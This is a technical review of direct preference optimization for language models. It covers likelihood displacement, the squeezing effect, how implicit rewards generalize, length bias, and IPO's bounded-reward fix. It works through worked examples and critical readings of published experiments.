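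"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five subsets of 512 pairs from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and trained models on each subset separately. The higher a subset's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and on the lowest-scoring subset it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the inner product of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls.

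This is good evidence that the score identifies the harmful pairs, but it may measure more than similarity. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one. More than 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. The subsets therefore differ in length as well as similarity, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

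### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) offers the squeezing effect as another explanation for why long DPO runs make even the desired outputs less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes the effect as DPO lowering the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in.

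The softmax produces this effect when training penalizes one token without rewarding another. Suppose the model assigns 70% probability to token A, 25% to token B and 5% to the rejected token. A gradient step of size 1 against the rejected token lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the logits of A and B by their own probabilities, 0.70 and 0.25. The new probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1%. Token A gains about 11 percentage points, 4 from the rejected token and 7 from B, even though the step penalized only the rejected token.

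This did not happen when each whole response had its own free logit, because the push to raise the chosen response's probability cancelled the side effects of the push to lower the rejected one's. But a language model computes a new softmax at every token. After the first token where the two responses differ, the model predicts the rest of each one from a different context, so the cancellation stops.

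The effect depends on how likely the rejected token was initially. If it starts at 70%, with A at 20% and B at 10%, the same step takes it to 59% and raises both A and B. Squeezing should therefore be worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces squeezing in models that take both images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones.

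*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model being trained, which are rarely so unlikely. It also reports a test in which extra training before DPO made the rejected responses less improbable, and other responses then lost probability more slowly. This slower loss is expected under the squeezing account, but the extra training also changed the starting model in other ways.

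Displacement is an outcome, and squeezing is one way to produce it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing and attributes it to the push against rejected responses, whose effects grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. In the "No" over "Never" experiment, "No" was already the most likely answer on average, yet it lost almost all of its probability. Squeezing alone would not predict that loss, and the geometry of the embeddings explains it better.

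Jian and colleagues present a theorem with a similar conclusion to Ren and Sutherland's. If a DPO step lowers the probability of the chosen response, it also lowers that of the rejected one, and the lost probability goes mainly to the most likely response, y*. The first part is sound, but the proof of the second assumes that all other responses have almost no probability and that their probabilities barely change. If the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, y* then has to gain it, so the theorem mostly restates its assumption. The assumption is implausible for open-ended text, where a model spreads its probability over a vast number of responses.

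Their experiment partly supports this. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it to prefer five correct answers over five incorrect ones, with y* in neither group. The probability of y* rose, but the correct answers also became more likely, so this was not displacement.

### Measurements of probability outside the data

Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem, a tree small enough to track every possible output. The model makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent neural network on three of these sequences, then on a single comparison between two of the three. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

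All three objectives moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, and most of it ended up on a few of them. The probability of the two compared sequences could shrink greatly. Results varied a lot between repetitions for all three objectives, and in one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. With free logits, training on one comparison could not have lowered the chosen sequence's probability, so the network's shared parameters probably caused this drop. A tree with 27 outcomes cannot show how large the effect is in a language model.

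In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) looked for the same shift in a real language model. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs and tracked log( π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x) ), the log of the total probability of the two compared responses. Under DPO it declined steadily as both responses became less likely, especially the rejected one.

Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must have gained what the compared responses lost, but this amount may be tiny. If a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−60, and losing all of it would make no visible difference to what the model writes. Cho and colleagues suggest that similar responses probably became less likely too, which would free far more probability. This is plausible because responses share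 the model's parameters, but they did not measure it or identify which responses gained. Their experiment was also a single run of a hundred passes over a small sample, which is a poor model of ordinary DPO training, where problems can start within the first pass.

The logarithm in the loss cannot alone make the chosen response's probability fall. One explanation for the fall is that the logarithm becomes steeper as the rejected response's probability nears zero, so the rejected response dominates training. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability itself. But training changes parameters, and with free logits the pushes on the two responses are equal in size at every probability.

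Dutulescu and colleagues suspect a more specific cause, which is that DPO penalizes every token in a rejected response, including the correct ones. A rejected solution to a math problem may contain nine correct steps and one mistake. The correct steps have gradients much like those of the chosen response, so penalizing them lowers the probability of correct reasoning that the model should keep. These tokens make g_w · g_l large in the earlier formula.

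Their method, GAW-PO, compares each rejected token's gradient with those of chosen responses and reduces the penalty where they align. At β = 0.002, where ordinary DPO scored close to zero on their benchmarks, GAW-PO averaged 47.8, better than DPO at any β in the sweep. To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, they also gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, the average under GAW-PO. This scored 45.7, and random weights scored 44.5.

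So roughly halving the penalty on all rejected tokens accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing which tokens to spare adds about two points. Choosing tokens helped much more on one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and uniform weights scored 62.4. The improvement from uniform weights could have two explanations. A smaller weight on the rejected response reduces the penalty on correct tokens, but it also means that lowering the probabilities of both responses by the same factor now raises the loss, as with the λ of Hejna and colleagues. The experiment supports the suspicion that penalizing correct tokens contributes to the problem, but it doesn't show how much.

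### Is the fall expected?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that falling likelihoods are no surprise. After the usual fine-tuning on the chosen responses, those responses look roughly like samples from the reference model. Averaging over them is then about the same as averaging over the reference model's own outputs:

average of log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) ≈ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

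This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's. Any training that changes the model makes the divergence positive and so must lower the average on the left.

To see whether the fall hurts performance, they plotted the Pythia models' win rates against the square root of this quantity, estimated on held-out data. Win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only after a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

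The curves justify the first half of that conclusion, but the second half follows only from the equation and depends on how closely the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model. In the free-logit example, the average log-ratio over the reference model's outputs is −0.06 after one step, while the chosen response's log-ratio is +0.69. When both responses in a pair come from the reference model and the better one is chosen, the chosen responses are not typical samples, so a good update could make them more likely on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites a version of the argument in which DPO "inevitably" lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. This is too strong, because the chosen responses became more likely on the low-CHES subsets.

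The equation also gives no limit on how far the likelihood should fall. It suggests a slight decline for a token that starts at 99% but does not explain a drop to 3%.

The push against rejected responses may be worth keeping, even though it causes much of the fall in probability. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the effects of DPO's two pushes separately and found that this one shaped the model's behavior outside the training distribution late in training. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalizes better than fine-tuning on good answers alone.

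### When the fall does harm

When training lowers the probability of a chosen response, the harm depends on whether the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. The size of the drop is a poor guide to the harm. In Razin and colleagues' table, the largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing "yes". In the smallest, from 0.65 to 0.44, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. The responses that gain probability can even be better than the chosen one, if the model extrapolates correctly from features they share with chosen responses.

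Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests and found that the models refused less often afterward. They sampled two responses per prompt from the model itself and labeled refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the winner. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability to compliance, much as preferring "No" over "Never" had moved it to "Yes".

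Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. The responses came from the models themselves, so sampling from the model being trained does not always prevent displacement, even if it reduces squeezing.

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there. Cho and colleagues got mixed results from DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability below its reference value. On an instruction-following benchmark, DPOP scored 26.5 to DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 72.5 to DPO's 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

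Displacing probability from chosen responses seems to do more harm in mathematics than in open-ended tasks such as giving advice. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on correct solutions to grade-school problems, which brought its accuracy to 44.3%, and DPO then lowered it to 35.4%. Adding a term that directly raises the likelihood of chosen responses helped modestly on these problems but not consistently on UltraFeedback. The accuracy figures do not prove that displacement caused the drop, but it would make sense, because most alternatives to a correct calculation are wrong, while a request for advice has many good answers and probability that leaves one can easily move to another.

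## How the implicit reward judges responses it has never seen

A model trained on preference comparisons has to apply what it learned to responses that nobody compared. The network uses the same parameters for every response, so each update also changes the implicit rewards of responses outside the dataset. Whether these changes help depends on which features those responses share with the chosen and rejected ones.

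### When shared features help

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues give an example in which DPO finds the best response even though it is missing from the data. Each of the three possible responses has two numerical features, which are (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃. The model has one weight per feature, and a response's logit is the weighted sum of its features. Both weights start at 1, so the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3. The data contain only comparisons between y₁ and y₂.

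The true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The paper gives the weights as 10 and 1, but these make y₁ the best response and y₃ the worst, which contradicts the result. The example works if the weights are 1 and 10, so the printed order is probably a mistake. The true rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are then 1, 5.5 and 10, and y₂ beats y₁ about 99% of the time.

When y₂ is preferred to y₁, training moves the weights in the direction of y₂'s features minus y₁'s, which is (−½, ½). This raises the second weight and lowers the first by the same amount. If the second weight exceeds the first by s, the logit of y₂ is s/2 above that of y₁, and the logit of y₃ is s above that of y₁. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when y₂'s margin over y₁ equals the true difference in reward, 4.5, so s = 9. The learned margin of y₃ over y₁ is therefore 9, which matches their true difference in reward even though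 the two were never compared.

| Stage of training | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| y₂ is twice as likely as y₁ | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Lowest loss | 0.01% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

The usual winner, y₂, loses probability throughout training. Its logit is always halfway between the other two logits, so its probability is highest when all three logits are equal. In this example, a fall in the chosen response's probability is a sign that training is working.

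In the earlier IPO example, y₃ could have almost any probability without affecting the loss. Here, the ratio of y₂'s probability to y₁'s fixes the difference between the weights, which in turn fixes the probability of y₃. Shared features can therefore constrain a response's probability even when no comparison links it to the other responses.

Song and colleagues checked this in a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely.

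They then removed the shared features, so that each of 500 responses had its own logit, and trained on comparisons among half of them. The average probability of the other half rose, although their rewards could be arbitrarily bad. Plain gradient descent would not cause this rise if the reference model were uniform. It raises one compared logit by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the compared responses' total probability can never fall below its starting value. An adaptive optimizer or a non-uniform reference model might explain the rise. Whatever the cause, training a model with separate logits multiplies the probabilities of all unseen responses by the same number, so it cannot favor the good ones over the bad ones.

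### When shared features mislead

With different features, the same mechanism raises the implicit reward of a bad response. Suppose the two features are helpfulness and length, and people care only about helpfulness. Response y₁ has features (0, 0), and y₂ is more helpful and longer, with features (1, 1). The unseen response y₃ is long and unhelpful, with features (−1, 4). The true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so people prefer y₂ to y₁ 73% of the time. Both weights start at zero.

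Since y₂ exceeds y₁ by 1 on both features, every update changes both weights equally. With β = 1, the loss reaches its minimum when the weights add up to 1, so training stops with each at ½. y₂'s implicit reward is then 1 higher than y₁'s, which is correct. But y₃'s implicit reward is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 4 = 1.5 higher than y₁'s, when it should be 1 lower.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (helpfulness, length) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 4) |
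| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability after DPO | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Probability under the RLHF optimum for the true reward | 24% | 67% | 9% |

A new comparison that varied only length would help, whereas more comparisons between y₁ and y₂ would not, because the model already predicts those perfectly. If annotators compared y₁ with a longer but equally helpful version, each would win half the time. The weight on length would then have to be 0 and the weight on helpfulness 1, which would give y₃ the right implicit reward even though y₃ is still absent from the data.

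Song and colleagues express this as a coverage condition on features. In a linear model, the features of the responses in the data must span every direction in which features can vary. Their example meets the condition, while the ramble example fails it because the data vary only along the direction (1, 1). The condition needs a small correction for preference data. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the differences between compared responses must span the differences among all responses.

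A language model learns its features instead of starting with such a list, and nobody knows in advance whether it will treat an unseen response as similar to the chosen one because of its meaning or its wording.

### Implicit and separate reward models as judges

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues compare how well explicit and implicit reward models rank unseen responses. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden embedding of the whole prompt and response by a vector of weights, called a linear head. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the response's tokens, so it depends on each token's unembedding as well as the hidden embeddings.

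To see why this matters, Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l changes the reward of some other response y. They keep the hidden embeddings fixed, so that only the linear head or the unembeddings can change. For a separate reward model, the change is proportional to

h(y) · ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) )

where h is the hidden embedding of the prompt together with the response. The reward of y rises if its embedding is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Embeddings capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain even if the two have no words in common.

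For the implicit reward, every token of y interacts with every token of the two training responses. Each interaction is the inner product of the hidden embeddings at those two positions, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p − q + overlap

Here p is the probability of y's token in the training response's context, and q is the probability of the training token in y's context. The overlap is the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts, summed over the vocabulary. Interactions with the chosen response add to the reward of y, and interactions with the rejected response subtract from it. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially when each token is likely in the other's context.

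For instance, suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 20%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%, and we train it to prefer "Yes" over "No". The overlap is 0.34. The coefficient between "Sure" and "Yes" is 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.36, and between "Sure" and "No" it is −0.06. The difference is −0.30, so "Sure" loses implicit reward although it means the same as "Yes". The same calculation for "Nope" also gives −0.30, so the training doesn't teach the model whether "Sure" or "Nope" is better.

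Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for responses of one token. If the hidden embeddings stay fixed and neither response in a test pair appears in the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50%, counting ties as half correct, however long training lasts. This is because the gradient for the unembedding of an absent token is zero, so the difference between two absent tokens' logits never changes. The loss does not constrain this difference, just as it does not constrain the difference in reward between unconnected responses.

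A separate reward model can do better under the same assumptions. Its linear head converges in direction to the max-margin separator, the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected embeddings by the widest gap. The model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this separator does. The number of such pairs depends entirely on the embeddings, so the theorem shows that a separate reward model can generalize but doesn't guarantee it.

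The assumption of fixed embeddings matters more for the implicit reward. In the displacement experiments, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely by moving the hidden embedding, which the theorem assumes is fixed. In a real network, training can therefore change the implicit reward of an unseen token for better or worse.

### Accuracy on paraphrases and new subjects

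Razin and colleagues tested the prediction without freezing any part of the model. They took 120 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones only about 2% of the time.

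An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward reversed the preference on the paraphrases rather than just failing to generalize to them. The wording of the responses may explain why. Two of the four original disagreeing responses start with "My judgement", and none of the agreeing ones starts with "My". But the paraphrases that express agreement start with "My response would be", so a model that has learned to avoid opening with "My" would give them a lower reward. If so, the implicit reward was clearly relying on surface tokens, but its accuracy could have been very different on other paraphrases.

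The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of comparisons between solutions to math problems. They then tested the models on held-out data from the same source, on responses with similar content but different wording, and on different subjects. To change the wording for UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

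| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The math results fit the theory best. The implicit reward's accuracy drops from near perfect to little better than chance, while the separate reward model's accuracy does not drop. However, the "different wording" test here is the math portion of another benchmark, RewardBench, rather than a set of paraphrases, so it may also differ from the training data in other ways.

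The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. The separate reward model did 8.7 points worse on reworded responses and the implicit reward only 4.4 points worse, so the gap between them shrank. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already differ from the training responses mainly in their wording, which would explain why the gap exists before any rewording. That's plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. The implicit reward's lead of about 10 points on math and code is another complication. Razin and colleagues don't explain it, but say that other factors probably affect generalization too.

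### Rival explanations

A common explanation for the implicit reward's lower accuracy is that DPO trains one model both to recognize good answers and to write them, while a separate reward model is trained only to recognize them. If writing good answers is harder than recognizing them, the implicit reward should be less accurate.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even if the model almost never generates a correct one. The implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 0.01, the value used in their experiments, a margin of 0.01 is enough for perfect accuracy, and the probability grows by a factor of at most about 2.7. A model that initially generates a correct answer once in a billion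 attempts could therefore reach perfect accuracy while still generating one only about three times in a billion.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After Pythia-1B was trained on 1,000 networks of ten points each, its implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes in new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model. The same model never produced a valid route when asked for one for each network. The difficulty of writing good answers might still hold back models trained with DPO, but it does not explain why their implicit rewards rank answers poorly.

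Two other differences between the reward models could have explained the gap. The implicit reward uses the hidden embeddings at every token, including early ones that cannot reflect the whole response, whereas a separate reward model normally uses only the last. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained separate reward models on the embeddings of all tokens, and when they trained implicit ones without the reference model.

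Ruling out these alternatives strengthens the case that token cues are a cause of poor ranking, but the evidence that poor ranking leads to overoptimization is weaker. Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of existing responses, not the quality of what the models write, and in the Pythia runs accuracy had little relation to win rate. There is still reason to expect harm, because in DPO a response whose implicit reward is too high is by definition one that training has already made too likely relative to the reference model. With a separate reward model, an overrated response does damage only if reinforcement learning finds it.

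### Length as a shortcut

Length is the best-known surface feature that preference training exploits. People often prefer longer answers, and models trained with DPO exaggerate this preference. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which responses kept getting longer during training after the win rate stopped improving.

To measure the effect in their Pythia models, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted the regression

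log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = γ × length of y + error

separately for each model size and checkpoint. They then compared R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. Length explained much more in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget, the distance the model could move from the reference model, was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features that predict the labels.

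The regression overstates how much the models reward length. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and for text sampled from the trained model, the average contribution at each position is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. If each token adds 0.1 on average, a 30-token summary has a log-ratio of about 3 and a 50-token summary about 5, even if training had nothing to do with length. This effect exists at every model size, so it alone does not explain why the 1B model differs from the larger ones. R² also depends on how much the log-ratio varies for other reasons, so it could fall at larger KL budgets because the model has learned other features, even if the effect of each extra token stays the same.

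Length is also unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in quality, because it explains most when the model stays close to the reference model, while overoptimization is worst when the model moves far away. Rafailov and colleagues tested this more directly by training the 2.8B model with a correction for length. The corrected model had higher win rates after adjusting for length, but it still overoptimized, possibly more than the ordinary model, and it did worse than the ordinary model at small KL budgets. Length is therefore at most one of several features that the models exploit.

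### Poor coverage or the wrong feature?

Rafailov and colleagues describe two common explanations for overoptimization in RLHF. Either the language model produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, or the reward model has learned a spurious correlation, such as one between length and quality.

In the ramble example, both descriptions are correct. The model learned to reward length because no comparison varied length alone. Adding y₃ to the data would have exposed the mistake, but so would a comparison between two responses quite unlike it. The data failed to cover a direction in feature space, and y₃ was one of many responses that lay along it.

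Coverage in this sense depends on the model as well as the data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, but on their agreement prompts only one kind could handle the paraphrases. The Pythia models of different sizes also trained on identical data, yet relied on length to different degrees. Knowing which responses the dataset contains would not have been enough to predict either result.

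Sometimes a model cannot learn the right ranking from any amount of data. Suppose that in Song and colleagues' example y₂ were the best response and y₃ the worst. With those features, the logit of y₂ is always halfway between the other two, so the model could never make y₂ the most likely response, even if annotators compared all three, whereas a larger model with more features could. Small models may rely on length for a similar reason. If so, greater capacity would help them more than better coverage. The Pythia results are compatible with this, but Rafailov and colleagues varied the model and not the comparisons, so their results cannot show how much a more varied dataset would have helped.

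## Why near-certain preferences make the KL penalty ineffective

An offline objective can fail even without missing responses or misleading features. Azar and colleagues found a problem with DPO that can occur with only two responses, both in the data. If one always beats the other, the DPO loss is lowest when the model never produces the loser, however large β is. They designed IPO to fix this, and their argument starts from a general objective that includes DPO and RLHF as special cases.

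### The reward behind DPO

Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that annotators prefer response y to response y′. Azar and colleagues consider every objective of the form

maximize the average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from the data distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never falls as its input rises. They call this Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO). The more often a response beats responses drawn from μ, the higher its reward, and Ψ converts the win probabilities into rewards.

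If Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, ΨPO has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. In that model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are exactly r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, and the constant makes no difference to which model is best. The solution therefore has the same form as before:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z, where R(y) is the average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) over y′

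Log-odds have no upper limit, and they rise fastest near certainty. Raising a win probability from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.75%, because both changes multiply the odds by four. As one response's chance of winning approaches 100%, the difference between its reward and the other response's goes to infinity.

The KL penalty, however, stays finite even when the model puts all its probability on one response y. The penalty is then β log(1/π_ref(y)). With β = 5 and two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, this is about 3.5, so a large enough difference in reward always outweighs it.

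The table shows how the penalty weakens in this two-response case. Under DPO, the winner's share of the probability is σ(log-odds / β). The last column gives the winner's share under IPO.

| How often the winner wins | Difference in reward under DPO | Winner's share under DPO | Winner's share under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 57% | 51.5% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 71% | 52.4% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 86% | 52.5% |
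| 100% | infinite | 100% | 52.5% |

The penalty fails completely only in the last row. In the other rows, a larger β still helps. A developer could hold the winner's share at 57% by raising β to about 17 for a 99% preference and 33 for a 99.99% one. The reward difference grows slowly, by about 2.3 each time the loser's chance of winning falls tenfold. If developers knew the true preference probabilities, the problem would be manageable, since annotators rarely agree 99.99% of the time. It becomes much more serious when developers have to estimate those probabilities from a few labels.

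### A bounded reward

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so a response's reward is its average probability of beating a response from the data distribution and always lies between 0 and 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with this win rate in place of the learned reward.

If the two responses are equally common in the data and one always wins, their rewards are 3/4 and 1/4, as in the earlier IPO example. The winner's share is therefore σ(1/(2β)). A large β now keeps the share near 50%, and a small β moves it toward 100%.

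Azar and colleagues then turn this objective into a loss on recorded comparisons. Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response, log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ), minus that of the rejected one. Each comparison enters the loss twice, once as a win, where the target for h is 1/β, and once as a defeat, where the target is 0. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, so IPO's target for h is 1/(2β).

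A model that meets this target can still prefer the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a rejected response that starts out e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the chosen one ends up e³, or about 20, times as likely. This is a drawback of an effective KL penalty, which keeps the model close enough to its starting point that a single comparison cannot always reverse its initial ranking.

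### Certainty from a few labels

A response with a true win rate of 80% has a 51% chance of winning all three of three comparisons and an 11% chance of winning all ten of ten. Whenever it wins them all, its recorded win rate is 100%, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero. Azar and colleagues consider this a substantial practical risk for language models, which have far more possible prompts and responses than anyone could label repeatedly.

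A pair with only one label always looks certain, whatever the true preference. Jiang and colleagues write that recorded preferences are deterministic in most cases. If the true preference for the better response is 80%, one label in five favors the worse response, and DPO then pushes the model just as hard toward the worse response.

Changing β does not solve this problem. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe β as the inverse temperature of a classifier, so it determines how far the log-probabilities must move to express a given level of confidence. If the labels require complete confidence, no finite movement is enough at any β.

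IPO handles single labels better than DPO because its target is proportional to the average label. Suppose again that y₁ beats y₂ 80% of the time and the two are equally common in the data. A single label sets the target for y₁'s log-ratio minus y₂'s at +1/(2β) with probability 0.8 and at −1/(2β) with probability 0.2. The average of these targets is 0.3/β, the same target that the true win rate would give. Under DPO, the two possible targets are plus and minus infinity, which have no meaningful average. IPO's target for any one pair is still wrong, but the errors can cancel if the model learns from many similar pairs.

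Statisticians had met the same problem by 1957, when the mathematician Lester Ford gave a condition for the Bradley-Terry model to have finite maximum-likelihood rewards. For every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group.

Ford's condition can be checked by turning each line in the earlier graph of comparisons into an arrow from the winner to the loser. The condition holds if every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. With N responses, this takes at least N comparisons, one more than the minimum needed to link them. A prompt fails the condition if it has only one comparison, or if any response has only won or only lost.

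The condition also shows when the argument about certain preferences does not apply to DPO. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ 75% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 75% of the time. The log-odds formula gives y₁ an infinite reward. But you can follow arrows from every response to every other, so the Bradley-Terry rewards that minimize the DPO loss are finite. The results differ because these preferences are cyclic and no Bradley-Terry model fits them. One certain preference therefore makes the KL penalty ineffective only if no chain of other results contradicts it.

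In an appendix, Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that the best-fitting rewards exist, which excludes cases where they diverge to infinity.

### Experiments with a few responses

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on small problems with no prompts, where a model only chooses among a fixed set of responses. The model had one logit per response, started from a uniform reference model, and trained for 18,000 steps with Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps and so keeps the logits moving after the gradient becomes small.

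In one experiment with three responses, y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c and y_a beat y_c, once each. Since y_a never lost, DPO gave it all the probability at every β. IPO's solution follows from its loss. Each place in the ranking multiplies a response's probability by e^(1/(3β)), which gives these results:

| β | y_a | y_b | y_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |

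IPO lets β control the outcome, as intended, but at β = 0.1 it is almost as extreme as DPO.

Another experiment concerned a response that never wins, which Azar and colleagues expect to be common in real data. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will appear rarely and may never win, and DPO then drives their probability to zero on almost no evidence. As explained earlier, the dataset printed for this experiment cannot have produced the reported result. Both responses in it also win at least once, so neither fits the description. An earlier version of the paper, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), prints the same dataset.

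The dataset "y_a beats y_b" and "y_c beats y_b" would fit the description, since it leaves y_a and y_c uncompared and y_b without a win. DPO would reduce the probability of y_b to zero and split the rest equally between y_a and y_c. IPO would give y_b a probability of 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1. The claim about responses that never win is therefore correct, even though the printed data do not support it.

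A larger experiment more closely matched the sparse preference data used to train language models. It had 1,000 equally good responses and 1,000 random comparisons, so each response appeared about twice. By chance, about 23% of responses would win every comparison they appeared in, and another 23% would lose every one. DPO concentrated probability on a few of the winners and lowered the probability of some losers to about e⁻⁵⁷, and β had little effect on this. IPO stayed close to uniform when β was large, but both methods did badly when β was small.

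In a version with 100 responses, both methods approached the correct answer as the number of comparisons grew, and IPO needed only a fraction of the data. However, these two tests favor IPO because the correct answer was the reference model. Any method that stays closer to that model will look better, and the reference model would get a perfect score without further training.

For the last experiment, Azar and colleagues chose preferences that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how often each row's response beats each column's, along with two averages over all four columns.

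| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 |
| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 38% | −1.15 |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 44% | −0.27 |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 69% | 0.82 |

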